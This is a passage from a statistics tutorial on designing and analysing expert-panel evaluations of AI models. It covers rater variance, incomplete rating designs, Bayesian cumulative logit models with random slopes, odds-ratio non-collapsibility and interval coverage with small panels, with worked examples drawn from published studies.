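The large differences, such as the gap in Gemini's completeness, would be in doubt only if experts disagreed very widely. The safety difference of 0.09 is less certain, even though its published interval is 0.045 to 0.138 and its p-value is below 0.001. A standard deviation among experts (σᵤ) of 0.1 points would be enough to undermine it as a claim about clinicians in general. The accuracy gap between ChatGPT and Grok is more certain than the safety difference but less certain than the large ones. The rheumatologists knew which model had written each answer, so their individual opinions about the companies could have increased σᵤ.

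Analysts who prefer resampling can fix the problem by drawing raters as well as items. Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, measured the effect using 350 chatbot conversations that the same 123 people had rated for safety. They simulated a comparison between a model whose responses matched the human ratings and a copy with 30% of its responses altered at random. One method drew a set of raters and kept it for every conversation, while the other drew new raters for each conversation, so no rater's habits carried over. With 5,000 ratings and accuracy as the measure, the p-value was 0.045 with the same raters throughout and 0.019 with new raters each time, so ignoring who gave which rating made the evidence look stronger than it was. Resampling raters requires rater identifiers, which published datasets often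 omit, as Pandita and colleagues point out.

### Planning a panel from a pilot

An evaluator can estimate the three standard deviations from a small pilot in which every rater scores every answer. The A-minus-B differences form a table with a row for each rater and a column for each item, and a standard two-way analysis of variance gives a mean square for raters, for items and for the residual. Then

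- σₑ² = residual mean square
- σᵤ² = (rater mean square − residual mean square) / number of items
- σᵥ² = (item mean square − residual mean square) / number of raters

If four raters and ten items gave mean squares of 1.265 for raters, 2.08 for items and 0.64 for the residual, the estimates would be σᵤ² = 0.0625, σᵥ² = 0.36 and σₑ² = 0.64, the values used in the example. A subtraction sometimes gives a negative number, which analysts usually replace with zero. In a small pilot, such a zero is weak evidence that the raters agree. Some programs, including the one by Hillis and Schartz, analyze the two scores separately instead of their difference, so the interaction variance they report is half of σᵤ².

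The evaluator also has to choose the smallest difference worth detecting. Hillis and Schartz advise basing this on what would matter in practice, not simply on the difference found in the pilot. For an 80% chance that the 95% interval excludes zero, the standard error must be no more than the chosen difference divided by 2.8, which is 0.107 for a difference of 0.3 points. With the example's standard deviations, five raters could not reach that standard error however many items they rated. Six would need about 440 items, eight about 120 and ten about 80.

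Hillis and Schartz found the same steep pattern in real data. Their pilot data came from a study in which five radiologists looked for a tear in the aorta on two kinds of heart-and-chest MRI from 114 patients. Accuracy was measured by the area under the curve, the probability that a reader gives a randomly chosen patient with the condition a higher rating than one without it. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.05 in accuracy, a new study would need 170 patients with six readers or 213 with five. With three readers, even 2,000 patients would be too few. If the conclusions had to apply only to the five readers in the study, 126 patients would be enough.

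Pilots estimate σᵤ imprecisely because they have few raters. If four raters' leanings have a standard deviation of 0.25, and the leanings follow a normal distribution, the 95% confidence interval for the true σᵤ runs from 0.14 to 0.93, even before allowing for noise in each rater's average. A cautious evaluator should therefore also plan with a value larger than the pilot's estimate. Without a pilot, the evaluator can guess the range that would contain 95% of experts' own A-minus-B differences and divide its width by 3.92. For example, a guessed range of −0.2 to 0.8 gives a σᵤ of about 0.26.

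### When each rater scores only some of the items

Experts' time is usually scarcer than questions, and there is no need for every expert to score every item. If each item goes to k of the R raters and all raters have equal workloads, the variance becomes

σᵤ²/R + σᵥ²/I + σₑ²/(k × I)

The rater part is still divided by the number of raters on the whole panel. The table shows about how many items the example needs for a standard error of 0.107, with each rater's share in brackets.

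| Raters | Every rater scores every item | Two raters per item | One rater per item |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 440 (440 each) | 640 (210 each) | 940 (160 each) |
| 8 | 120 (120 each) | 190 (46 each) | 270 (34 each) |
| 10 | 80 (80 each) | 130 (26 each) | 190 (19 each) |
| 12 | 65 (65 each) | 110 (18 each) | 160 (13 each) |

Eight experts could give the same precision with less than a third of the work if each scored a separate set of items. But the comparison would then have no measure of agreement between experts and no second opinion on a dangerous answer. Having two experts score each item provides both with modest extra work.

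Wang and colleagues used this type of design in a separate evaluation by 50 psychology students. Each student scored seven models' responses to 10 of 100 conversations, so every conversation had five raters. With the example's standard deviations, this design would give a standard error of 0.078 for the difference between two models. Having five students each score all 100 conversations would give the same number of scores but a standard error of 0.132.

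Such designs work only if the same rater scores all the models' answers to an item. Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability*, tested this with nearly 140,000 ratings of machine translation by professional translators. They used the ratings to simulate many smaller studies and measured how often a repeat study put the systems in the same order wherever the original had found a significant difference. For English to German, this happened about twice as often when one translator rated all the systems' versions of a document as when translations were assigned at random. Giving each model its own raters takes more raters. In the MRI example, Hillis and Schartz calculate that it would take 20 readers to match the power of eight who read both kinds of scan, with about the same number of patients.

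Riley and colleagues also recommend equal workloads. One reason may be that, under the formula, uneven workloads make the rater part larger. If one of eight raters scores half the items and the others share the rest equally, the rater part is as large as it would be with 3.5 raters with equal workloads. In their own data, equal workloads made results more stable for English to German but less stable for English to Chinese, which they attribute to noisier ratings of individual documents.

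For a panel that grades answers, the closer guide to the number of ratings per item is the study by Riley and colleagues, in which translators graded the systems' output. It found that one rating for each of n documents gave more stable rankings than two ratings for each of n/2, as the formula predicts for a fixed pool of raters. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) found that, for a fixed total, as many as 100 ratings per item could give more reproducible results than fewer. That study uses people's responses as the standard with which a model's responses are compared, and when people disagree, it takes many of them to establish the standard.

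A rotating scheme links raters through the documents they share. For English-to-German translation, seven translators rated documents in overlapping groups of three: A, B and C took one batch, B, C and D the next, and so on around the circle. Each translator shared documents with four others, which allows an analyst to compare their severity. *Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models* used an incomplete design with 90 questions to limit the burden on five physicians, and presented the results as a description of question difficulty, not as a test of whether physicians or models did better.

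Partial designs can also fail if raters drop out or choose their own items. In *L2-Bench* (2026), an evaluation of AI models for language teaching, only 60% of the items reached the target of three raters, and some of the planned analyses were no longer feasible. The paper recommends releasing items in batches, each only after the previous batch has all its ratings.

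## How is a Bayesian model of panel ratings built and read?

The variance formula treats ratings as plain numbers and works best when the table of scores has no gaps. Real panels produce ordinal scores, and some raters skip some items. A regression model can use every available score, and it estimates the difference between two AI models, the raters' habits and the difficulty of the items together. The Bayesian version gives a joint posterior for all of these.

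The company Guide Labs fitted such a model for *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*. Its automated pipeline had sorted text into more than 33,000 concepts, and an AI model had named them. To check whether the names made sense, the team showed nine people lists of words that are unusually common in a concept's texts and asked them to name each list. Eight people then rated, from 1 to 5, how well each of five candidate names fitted a list. One name was AI-written, two usually came from the earlier naming task, and two were decoys from similar concepts. The raters did not know where each name came from, and nobody rated a name they had written.

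The eight raters gave 1,025 ratings on 34 concepts, including 205 of AI-written names and 402 of human-written ones. All eight rated the same 20 concepts, but only about three rated each of the other 14. The two kinds of name stand in for the two AI models in an ordinary comparison. The raters were not specialists in every concept's subject, so the study is more useful as an example of the method than as evidence of expert opinion.

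### Hidden quality and cut points

A *cumulative logit model* assumes that raters perceive quality on a continuous scale and choose a score according to where their perception falls among a set of cut points. A scale from 1 to 5 has four cut points. Perceived quality is a predicted value, η (eta), plus random noise from a logistic distribution, a bell curve with slightly heavier tails than the normal. The probability of a score of k or lower is then

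P(score ≤ k) = 1 / (1 + exp[−(τₖ − η)])

where τₖ is the cut point between k and k + 1. *Adapt the Object to the Subject* (2026), a study of software engineering, uses normal noise instead, which gives the *probit* version. The two usually lead to similar conclusions, although their units differ.

Suppose the cut points are −3, −1.5, −0.5 and 1, and that η is 0 for model B's answers and 1 for model A's.

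| Model | Score 1 | Score 2 | Score 3 | Score 4 | Score 5 | 4 or 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B (η = 0) | 5% | 13% | 20% | 35% | 27% | 62% |
| A (η = 1) | 2% | 6% | 11% | 32% | 50% | 82% |

The odds of a 4 or 5 are 1.65 for B and 4.48 for A, so the *odds ratio* is 2.72. It is the same at every other cut point, because A's whole distribution has moved up by one unit and exp(1) is 2.72. The probability of a 4 or 5 rises by a smaller factor, from 62% to 82%.

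The *proportional-odds* assumption is that one ratio applies at every cut point. It fails if, for example, model A earns more 5s than B but also more 1s. A single odds ratio would then average the benefit of the 5s and the danger of the 1s into one number that favours A. Selman et al. (2025), in *Evaluating the performance of Bayesian cumulative logistic models in randomised controlled trials*, cite a review of COVID trials in which the single ratio could differ substantially from the ratio at the clinically important cut point. A *partial* proportional-odds model lets the ratio vary between cut points, but it needs enough low scores to estimate the ratio at the bottom of the scale.

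### Adding raters and items

So far η depends only on which model wrote the answer. In the study of concept names it has five parts:

η = type of name + rater + concept + context + individual name

The type effect is zero for human-written names, so the coefficient for AI-written names, β, is the difference between AI-written and human-written names. The other four parts are *random intercepts*, amounts the model adds to every rating in a group. A strict rater has a negative intercept, and so does a concept whose word list is hard to name. The context is apparently one rater's session with one concept's candidates.

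Raters and concepts are *crossed* because each rater scored many concepts and most concepts had several raters. According to *Intuitive Logic Revisited*, a paper on reasoning experiments, traditional methods could treat only one such group as random at a time, so researchers ran one analysis for participants and another for items.

The model assumes that the intercepts in each group come from a normal distribution, and it estimates that distribution's standard deviation from the data. This pulls uncertain estimates towards the average. If two raters give equally low scores, but one has rated three answers and the other three hundred, the first rater's estimated severity will be much closer to the average.

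The rater intercept adds little to the uncertainty of β because rater severity again largely cancels. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) makes the same point about question categories, where an intercept adds comparatively little to the standard error of a difference because every model answers questions in every category. Including an intercept for the individual name does widen the interval for β, much as the item part does in the variance formula. Each name belongs to only one type, and there was one AI-written name per concept, so a few names that happened to be good could raise the average for the whole type.

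### When raters disagree about the gap

A rater intercept lets one rater be stricter than another, but the model still assumes that all raters perceive the same gap between A and B. A *random slope* gives each rater a separate gap:

η = (β + sᵣ) × [answer is from A] + rater + item

The bracket equals 1 for A's answers and 0 for B's. The term sᵣ is the rater-by-model interaction, measured here in log-odds.

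Suppose four raters each score both models on 50 items, and separate analyses of each rater's scores give log odds ratios of 1.6, 1.2, 0.2 and −0.2. Their average is 0.7, an odds ratio of 2.0. A statistical model with intercepts only would treat the 400 ratings as repeated evidence about one shared gap, giving a standard error of about 0.18 and a 95% interval for the odds ratio from 1.4 to 2.9. But the raters differ, and an ordinary 95% confidence interval for the mean of the four log odds ratios runs from 0.5 to 7.7 when converted to an odds ratio. More items would narrow the first interval but hardly change the second.

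Simulations in *Random effects structure for testing interactions in linear mixed-effects models* show how quickly the error grows. There was no true effect, so a valid test would have found a significant one about 5% of the time. (The effect being tested was an interaction of three factors, but the mechanism is the same.)

| Repetitions per condition | Intercepts only | All slopes except the relevant one | All slopes |
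|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6.9% | 10.2% | 4.6% |
| 8 | 12.4% | 15.9% | 5.7% |
| 16 | 19.7% | 24.1% | 6.2% |

Barr, Levy and colleagues (2013), in *Random effects structure for confirmatory hypothesis testing*, recommended including every random effect that the design justifies. Bates, Kliegl and colleagues (2015), in *Parsimonious Mixed Models*, replied that such models are often too complex for the data. They may fail to converge or may converge to uninterpretable results, and Bayesian models with weak priors have the same problem. *Balancing Type I Error and Power in Linear Mixed Models* (2015) adds that unnecessary slopes can make a real effect harder to detect.

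The dispute matters less for a panel comparison than it first appears, because a claim about experts in general depends mainly on one slope, each rater's gap in scores between the models. An analyst with too little data should therefore simplify other parts of the model first. Dropping that slope because it does not significantly improve the fit is risky, since the improvement will rarely be significant with only four raters. Keeping it makes the result sensitive to the prior for how much raters vary.

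Many published analyses leave out the rater slope. The study of concept names has none, and the ordinal models in *Are Caption Metrics Broken?* have intercepts for participants and videos but no slopes.

### Sampling from the posterior

The posterior from eight votes and a uniform prior has a simple formula, but the posterior for a model with dozens of intercepts does not, so software draws a large sample from it instead, usually by *Markov chain Monte Carlo* (MCMC). In the simplest form of MCMC, the program starts with arbitrary values for all the unknowns and repeatedly proposes a small random change. It accepts any change that raises the posterior density. If a change would reduce the density to a third, the program accepts it with a probability of one third. Over thousands of steps, the program visits each region of values in proportion to its posterior probability.

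Each draw contains one value for every parameter, including β. The analyst converts each β into an odds ratio, and the middle 95% of these ratios is the equal-tailed credible interval. The share of draws with a ratio above 1 is the posterior probability that A rates higher. Because each draw also includes the cut points and intercepts, the analyst can use the same draws to calculate an interval for the percentage of answers that would score 4 or 5.

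The early draws depend on the starting values, so analysts discard them. They also run several *chains* from different starting points to see whether all of them reach the same region. *Graded strength of comparative illusions is explained by Bayesian inference* (2025), which modelled people's ratings of odd sentences, ran four chains of 2,000 steps and discarded the first half of each, leaving 4,000 draws. *R-hat* compares the variation between chains with the variation within them. It is close to 1 when the chains agree, as it was for every coefficient in that study. Analysts also check the *effective sample size*, which is the number of independent draws that would contain the same amount of information. Successive draws resemble each other, so 4,000 draws may contain only as much information as a few hundred independent ones.

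These checks show whether the program has sampled the posterior properly, but not whether the model suits the data. An intercept-only model can converge and still give an interval that is too narrow.

A *posterior predictive check* tests the model itself. The analyst uses the draws to simulate many new sets of ratings and compares them with the real set. The comparison has to use a feature that matters for the conclusion, such as the number of 1s each model received. In the example with four raters, the useful feature is the spread of their separate log odds ratios, which have a standard deviation of 0.84. If all four raters perceived the same gap, chance alone would typically give a standard deviation of about 0.37, and only about one simulated set in 700 would reach 0.84. The model therefore needs a rater slope. Comparing only the overall averages would have missed this, because an intercept-only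 model can reproduce them well.

### Reading the result for the concept names

The model's odds ratio of 2.38 in favour of AI-written names is easier to judge as a percentage. Human-written names received a 4 or 5 in 63% of ratings, which is odds of 0.63/0.37, or 1.70. Multiplying by 2.38 gives odds of 4.05 for AI-written names, which converts back to 4.05/5.05, or 80%, close to the 79% observed. At the ends of the credible interval, 1.23 and 4.01, the same calculation gives 68% and 87%, so the advantage could be as small as 5 percentage points or as large as 24. The posterior probability of 0.99 applies only to the direction of the difference.

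Guide Labs also analyzed the ratings in two simpler ways. One was the plain-number analysis described earlier. The other paired each human-written name with the AI-written name that the same rater had scored for the same concept, which gave 402 pairs. The AI-written name won with probability 0.62. An odds ratio (OR) implies a winning probability of its own:

P(win) = OR × (OR − 1 − ln OR) / (OR − 1)²

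For 2.38 this is 0.64, so all three analyses agree on the size and direction of the advantage but differ in how certain it is. The last column below shows each estimated advantage, as a log odds ratio, divided by its approximate standard error.

| Analysis | Estimate | 95% interval | Standard errors from no advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cumulative logit model | odds ratio 2.38 | 1.23 to 4.01 | 2.9 |
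| Plain numbers | +0.47 points | 0.28 to 0.65 | 5.0 |
| Paired wins | 0.62 | 0.58 to 0.66 | 5.9 |

The most likely explanation is that the simpler analyses include less of the variation. The plain-number analysis was a mixed model, but the paper does not list its random effects. Treating all 607 ratings of the two types as independent would give a standard error of 0.093 points, almost the same as the 0.094 implied by the published interval. If names of the same type varied much in quality and the analysis had allowed for that, the interval should have been wider.

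For the paired wins, the team resampled clusters of data, but the paper does not define the clusters. The narrow interval would be good evidence that the eight raters had similar preferences if each cluster was one rater, but weak evidence if each cluster was one rater's scores for one concept. Treating the pairs as independent, with no ties, would give an interval from 0.57 to 0.67, so the clustering made no visible difference.

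The cumulative logit model is the most cautious of the three, but without a rater slope its interval describes the average preference of these eight people. Its standard error is about 0.30 on the log-odds scale. With eight raters, the standard deviation of their individual gaps would have to be about 0.8 or 0.9 for the interval to include 1. That is roughly as large as the average advantage, and would mean that about one such person in six preferred the human-written names. Raters could quite possibly disagree that much about a matter of taste such as naming, and the paper does not report each rater's gap.

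The study's power analysis deserves similar caution. In its simulation, the probability of detecting the observed advantage with about 20 fully rated concepts was above 0.99. But an advantage of 2.9 standard errors corresponds to only about 80% power, so the simulation probably left out some of the variation that widened the main interval.

Nine people wrote all the human names, and the equation has no term for the writer. A conclusion about human-written names in general would need one, for the same reason that a conclusion about experts in general needs a rater slope.

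### Why an odds ratio of 51.8 can become 21.3

An odds ratio also depends on which other effects are in the model. In *Guideline-Concordant Answer Quality of Five Large Language Models on Indication Criteria*, Alalman, Scheyerer and colleagues (2026) put 26 questions from a German guideline on hip replacement to five AI products. Three orthopaedic surgeons, who did not know which product wrote each answer, agreed on an accuracy score from 1 to 4 for each one. The main analysis used a cumulative logit model with a random intercept for each question and ordinary confidence intervals. The model could not include rater effects because the surgeons' separate scores were not kept.

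The table compares four products with the fifth, Consensus Premium, which answers from research papers.

| Product | Odds ratio with question effects | Odds ratio without them | Approximate prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 51.8 | 21.3 | 22.7 |
| GPT-4 | 35.4 | 15.2 | 16.8 |
| GPT-4o mini | 9.5 | 5.8 | 5.9 |
| Gemini Advanced | 5.4 | 3.6 | 3.8 |

The same 130 scores produced both sets of ratios, and a simple example shows why they differ. Suppose half the questions are easy and half are hard. On easy questions, model B gives a good answer 75% of the time and model A 96.4%. On hard questions, B does so 25% of the time and A 75%. The odds ratio is 9 for each kind of question. Over all questions, B gives a good answer 50% of the time and A 85.7%, so the odds ratio is only 6. Both models answered the same questions, so nothing has biased the comparison. The ratio shrinks because averaging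 probabilities is not the same as averaging log-odds.

Statisticians call this *non-collapsibility*. *Making apples from oranges* explains that it occurs even in an ideal randomized trial of any size, whenever the added variable helps to predict the outcome. When question difficulty follows a normal distribution with variance σ², a standard approximation divides the log odds ratio by √(1 + 0.346σ²). The hip study's estimate of σ² was 1.73, which gives the predictions in the last column of the table. They are close to the published ratios, so non-collapsibility explains nearly all of the change.

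Both odds ratios are valid. The 51.8 compares GPT-4o and Consensus Premium on the same question, while the 21.3 compares their answers across the whole set. Including question effects did not reveal a larger advantage, and it barely changed the strength of the evidence. On the log scale, GPT-4o's lead is 5.4 standard errors from zero with question effects and 5.0 without them. Readers who rank studies by odds ratio could easily mistake a difference between statistical models for a difference between AI models.

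For the same reason, the raw rates of 79% and 63% in the study of concept names give an odds ratio of 2.2, slightly below the model's 2.38. The model's figure applies to a given rater and concept, so multiplying the raw odds by it is a useful check but not an exact conversion.

Differences in percentages do not have this problem, as *Demystifying estimands in cluster-randomised trials* shows. In the example, A leads by 21.4 points on easy questions and 50 on hard ones, and these average to the overall lead of 35.7. For the hip study, the clearest summary is that 25 of GPT-4o's 26 answers were good or excellent, compared with 15 of Consensus Premium's 26. The difference is 38.5 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 19.2 to 57.7.

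Very large odds ratios are also sensitive to single ratings. Only one of Consensus Premium's answers was rated excellent, compared with 19 of GPT-4o's, which gives a raw odds ratio of 68 at that cut point. If the surgeons had rated one more of Consensus Premium's answers excellent, the ratio would have been 33. The published odds ratio of 51.8 has an interval from 12.4 to 215.9, which reflects how imprecise an estimate of such an extreme ratio is with only 26 questions.

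### The same idea in educational testing

The many-facet Rasch model, which corrects for rater severity, has largely the same parts as a cumulative logit model. Its ability term corresponds to the model effect, and its difficulty and severity terms correspond to the intercepts. The main difference is that the Rasch model compares each score with the one just below it, while the cumulative model compares all the scores above a cut point with all those below. In the Rasch model, a rater who is one unit more severe divides the odds of giving each score, rather than the one just below it, by 2.72.

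When a model does not fit, a regression modeller would usually add a term. *Rating the Raters* (2026) explains that Rasch analysts instead keep the model and treat poor fit as information about the raters, the items or the quality being measured. If one physician's scores do not fit, they would investigate how that physician uses the scale. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) fitted Rasch models to ratings of summaries and checked the prediction errors, how well the results separated good summaries from bad, and whether raters had used all five scores.

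The standard Rasch model has the same weakness as a regression with intercepts only, because it holds each rater's severity constant. It also treats twenty raters' scores for one answer almost like scores for twenty different answers, which makes its estimate of the AI model's ability look far more certain than it is.

*Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (Mignemi, Martinková and Paganin, 2026) addresses both problems in a Bayesian extension. One new term allows for a rater being unusually harsh or kind to a particular subject (the person or thing being assessed). If the subjects are AI models, this is the rater-by-model interaction. A second term allows for a subject doing unexpectedly well or badly on a particular item. With this term included, adding raters cannot make up for having too few items. The *dynamic* part accounts for the order of rating. A rater may judge an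 answer more harshly after seeing an excellent one, and raters may get better at telling good answers from bad with practice.

Mignemi and colleagues tested the extension on ratings from a panel of five experts. The panel scored 30 Japanese dental students on 30 aspects of a recorded patient interview, using a four-point scale. Two raters scored every student, and the other three scored ten students each. The table reports WAIC, which estimates how well a model would predict new ratings. Lower values are better. All three models used the same flexible distribution for the students' ability.

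| Model | WAIC |
|---|---|
| Earlier model, without the two interactions | 3,352 |
| With rater-by-student and item-by-student terms | 2,294 |
| With order effects as well | 2,269 |

Nearly all of the improvement came from the interactions. The order effects are doubtful, because the dataset did not record the true order of rating and every rater's interval for the influence of the previous student included zero. In the simplest simulation, the typical error in the estimated abilities fell from 1.23 to 0.71 when the model included the interactions, but the data were simulated with such interactions.

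The extension estimates a separate spread of biases for each rater, which is feasible when a rater has scored ten or thirty students. In a comparison of two AI models, each rater has only two biases, far too few to estimate a spread. A random-slope model assumes one spread for the whole panel, so it can estimate that spread from all the raters together.

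## Are the intervals right 95% of the time with only a few raters?

A random-slope model has to estimate how much raters disagree about the gap between two AI models. With a panel of four, that estimate rests on only four gaps. If it is too low, the interval will be too narrow, and nothing in the printed result shows this. Simulations can measure how often this happens, because whoever writes the simulation sets the true gap.

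### How a coverage test works

To measure coverage, the analyst picks a true value, generates artificial ratings from it, and checks whether the 95% interval calculated from those ratings contains the true value. Repeating this many times gives an estimate of coverage, which is the share of intervals that contain the true value. This estimate has its own margin of error. If a method's true coverage is 95%, the estimate will usually fall between 92.5% and 97.5% with 300 repetitions, and between 94.6% and 95.4% with 10,000.

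The result also depends on how the analyst picks the true value. If each repetition draws a new true value from the same prior that the Bayesian analysis uses, and the likelihood is also right, 95% credible intervals are guaranteed to contain the truth 95% of the time on average, for any prior and any amount of data. This is because the posterior then exactly describes where the truth is likely to be. Such a test can reveal a programming mistake, but it can't show whether the prior was sensible.

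Holding the true value fixed is a harder test. The table shows the results for panels of eight experts who each prefer model A or model B, with a uniform prior and equal-tailed intervals.

| True share of experts who prefer A | Coverage of the 95% credible interval |
|---|---|
| 50% | 93% |
| 80% | 94% |
| 90% | 96% |
| 99.9% | 0% |

In the last row almost every panel is unanimous, and a unanimous panel's interval has an upper limit of 99.7%. The coverage averaged over all shares from 0 to 100% is exactly 95%.

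### Simulations of small tests

The earlier simulations of right and wrong answers, in which the textbook interval contained the true value less than 95% of the time, come from *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025). The central limit theorem (CLT) justifies the textbook formula when samples are large. Each experiment used 100 true values, with 200 artificial datasets per value at each of four sizes, for a total of 80,000 datasets. The main experiments drew the true values from the same prior that the Bayesian analysis used, which nearly guaranteed good coverage for the Bayesian intervals but not for Wilson's interval.

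Bowyer and colleagues addressed this objection in an appendix. They kept the uniform prior for the analysis but drew the true accuracies from other distributions, such as one concentrated around 83%, or fixed them at 50%, 80% or 95%. The mismatch mostly made the Bayesian intervals too wide, and the problem shrank quickly as the number of questions grew, so the case against the textbook formula still holds.

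They make a stronger claim for Bayesian methods when the data are more complicated. In one experiment, several questions shared a passage of text, much as many ratings share a rater. The standard correction for such clusters still gave intervals that were too narrow in small tests, and only a Bayesian model that included the clusters had the right coverage. It assumed that each cluster's accuracy comes from a Beta distribution with parameters dθ and d(1 − θ), where θ is the overall accuracy and a large d means that the clusters are alike. The simulation drew d from the same distribution that the analysis used as its prior, and the appendix varied θ but not d. The experiments therefore didn't test the main danger with a small panel, which is a wrong prior for the spread among raters, the counterpart of d.

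Bowyer and colleagues recommend Wilson's interval or the Beta posterior for one model's accuracy. To compare two models, they recommend sampling from the posterior of the difference or the odds ratio, preferably with a statistical model that pairs the two models' answers to each question. They reject *t intervals*, which replace the multiplier 1.96 with a larger one for small samples. When they compared two models, these intervals had better coverage than the textbook ones, but in the smallest tests they were more than 1 wide, even though the difference can only range from −1 to 1.

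A year later, *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) tested many more methods on samples of 15 to 100 items. The simulations used a range of fixed distributions, including some with scores clustered at one end of the scale, so the true values were not drawn from any method's own prior. The table shows some results for the difference between two models that answered the same items. "Worst coverage" is the lowest coverage in any single scenario.

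| Scores | Method | Average coverage | Worst coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right or wrong | Bayesian paired method from Bowyer and colleagues | 97.4% | 89.0% |
| Right or wrong | Bonett–Price interval (frequentist) | 97.9% | 91.7% |
| 1 to 5 | t interval | 94.7% | 74.0% |
| 1 to 5 | t interval on a transformed scale | 95.0% | 89.0% |
| 1 to 5 | Bayesian normal model | 95.2% | 87.3% |
| 1 to 5 | Ordinary bootstrap | 93.2% | 70.3% |

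Arawjo prefers the Bonett–Price interval for right-or-wrong scores because of its worst-case coverage and speed. Its advantage in coverage is small and, with 300 repetitions per scenario, could be partly chance. The t interval's 74% coverage on 1 to 5 scores is too low to be explained by chance. A likely cause is that two good models often get identical scores, so nearly all the differences in a small sample can be zero, which makes the estimated spread far too small. Transforming the scale fixed most of the shortfall in coverage without a prior.

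The sample size in all these tests is the number of questions or items. Arawjo's software reports no statistics for fewer than 15 items, and most expert panels have fewer than 15 members. The findings are useful for choosing a method when raters are fixed, but they are only indirect evidence about how the intervals perform when four people represent a profession.

### Few data points and few raters

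The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, has promoted Bayesian models for small evaluations. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) describes a method and software for data with several levels, such as repeated attempts at questions within subjects. It cites statistics textbooks for the claim that such models give stable and valid estimates with fewer than 20 data points.

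The reason is *partial pooling*, which pulls uncertain estimates towards the average, as random intercepts do. The strength of the pull depends on how much the subjects, or the raters in a panel, seem to differ. An analyst needs a reasonable number of subjects or raters to estimate that variation well, so partial pooling helps little when a panel has few raters.

The summary of the UK AI Security Institute's *HiBayES* describes three trials on public benchmarks: one model across several subjects, two models across several subjects, and several models on multi-step tasks. The trials show that the method can handle uneven numbers of questions and tasks that a model always or never solves. In the two-model trial, the method and ordinary t tests suggested similar differences between the models. None of the trials involves human raters, and they can't measure coverage because nobody knows the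 true values for real benchmarks. The t interval was developed for small samples and is exact for any sample of two or more independent values from a normal distribution, although the paper describes t tests as strictly valid only for large samples.

Better evidence about intervals with few groups comes from tests whose questions share a few sources. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) studied maths problems made from templates and programming tasks from software projects. Ten variants of one template provide little more information than one, just as more answers from the same raters add little information about how raters in general differ. Qiu drew many small tests from large sets of results and compared each test's interval with the score on the whole set.

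With 100 maths problems from 10 templates, intervals calculated without accounting for the templates contained the true value only 51% of the time. Resampling whole templates raised this to 85%. For programming tests of 40 tasks, intervals from resampling whole projects contained the true value 91% of the time with eight projects, 82% with four, 53% with two and 0% with one. Resampling raters is right in principle, but with a panel of three or four, the intervals may also miss the true value too often because so few raters cannot represent the full range of opinion.

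Qiu's remedy was to take the variation between sources from elsewhere. For the maths problems, Qiu estimated it from 15 original questions outside the test, and for the programming tasks from 10 earlier AI systems' results. The formula multiplies the width of the ordinary interval by

√[1 + (V − 1)ρ]

where V is the number of problems per source and ρ is the share of the variation that lies between sources. With ten variants per template and a ρ of 0.74, the factor is 2.77. For a model's average success on a single attempt, coverage returned to between 93% and 98%. For success within 16 attempts it remained as low as 76%, probably in part because the outside data gave a poor estimate of ρ. Borrowed information therefore helps only if it is itself reasonably accurate.

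### One panel, three intervals

Suppose four experts each score many answers from models A and B, and the experts' average differences (A minus B) are 0.0, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 points. We want an interval for δ, the average difference among all such experts on the same questions. We treat the four experts as a random sample and assume their differences are normally distributed with an unknown standard deviation σ.

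The mean difference is 0.25. The deviations from it are −0.25, −0.05, 0.05 and 0.25, and their squares add up to S = 0.13. The standard deviation is √(0.13/3), or 0.208, and dividing by √4 gives a standard error of 0.104.

If the analyst treats 0.208 as the known value of σ, the interval is 0.25 ± 1.96 × 0.104, which is 0.05 to 0.45.

If σ is unknown, the likelihood for n experts is proportional to

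σ⁻ⁿ × exp{−[S + n(δ − 0.25)²] / 2σ²}

and the analyst also needs a prior for σ. The prior for δ is flat throughout. The standard choice for σ is a density proportional to 1/σ, which makes a value between 0.1 and 0.2 as probable as one between 1 and 2. Multiplying by it and integrating over σ gives

posterior(δ) ∝ [S + n(δ − 0.25)²]^(−n/2)

This is a t distribution with n − 1 = 3 degrees of freedom and a scale of √{S/[n(n − 1)]}, which is again 0.104. Its 95% multiplier is 3.182, so the interval is 0.25 ± 3.182 × 0.104, or −0.08 to 0.58. The ordinary t interval is identical because it uses the same formula.

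A prior that is flat in σ looks just as neutral. It changes the exponent in the posterior from −n/2 to −(n − 1)/2, which leaves n − 2 = 2 degrees of freedom. The scale becomes √{S/[n(n − 2)]}, or 0.127. The multiplier for two degrees of freedom is 4.303, so the 95% interval is 0.25 ± 4.303 × 0.127, or −0.30 to 0.80.

| Assumption about σ | 95% interval | Probability that δ is above zero |
|---|---|---|
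| Known to be 0.208 | 0.05 to 0.45 | 0.99 |
| Prior proportional to 1/σ | −0.08 to 0.58 | 0.95 |
| Flat prior on σ | −0.30 to 0.80 | 0.91 |

The flat prior gives the widest interval because it makes a σ between 1 and 2 ten times as probable as one between 0.1 and 0.2. On a scale from 1 to 5, a σ of 2 would mean two experts typically disagree by more than two points about the gap between the models. The four differences here are so close together that a σ of 2 is very unlikely, but σ could still be several times larger than 0.208.

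The coverage of all three kinds of interval can be calculated exactly for normally distributed differences.

| Experts | σ treated as known | 1/σ prior or t interval | Flat prior on σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 81% | 95% | 99.7% |
| 4 | 86% | 95% | 99% |
| 6 | 89% | 95% | 97% |
| 8 | 91% | 95% | 97% |
| 12 | 92% | 95% | 96% |

With four experts, a 95% interval that treats σ as known misses the true value about three times as often as it should. The flat prior makes intervals too wide, especially for small panels. Its interval is about four times as wide as the t interval with three experts, but only 6% wider with twelve.

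### What frequentist methods can do

For a simple table of one difference per expert, few methods improve on the t interval. It has the right coverage for any value of σ, needs no prior and takes a minute to calculate. It also matches the most common Bayesian interval. The arguments against using it when answers are scored right or wrong are weaker here, because an expert's average over many items is nearly continuous.

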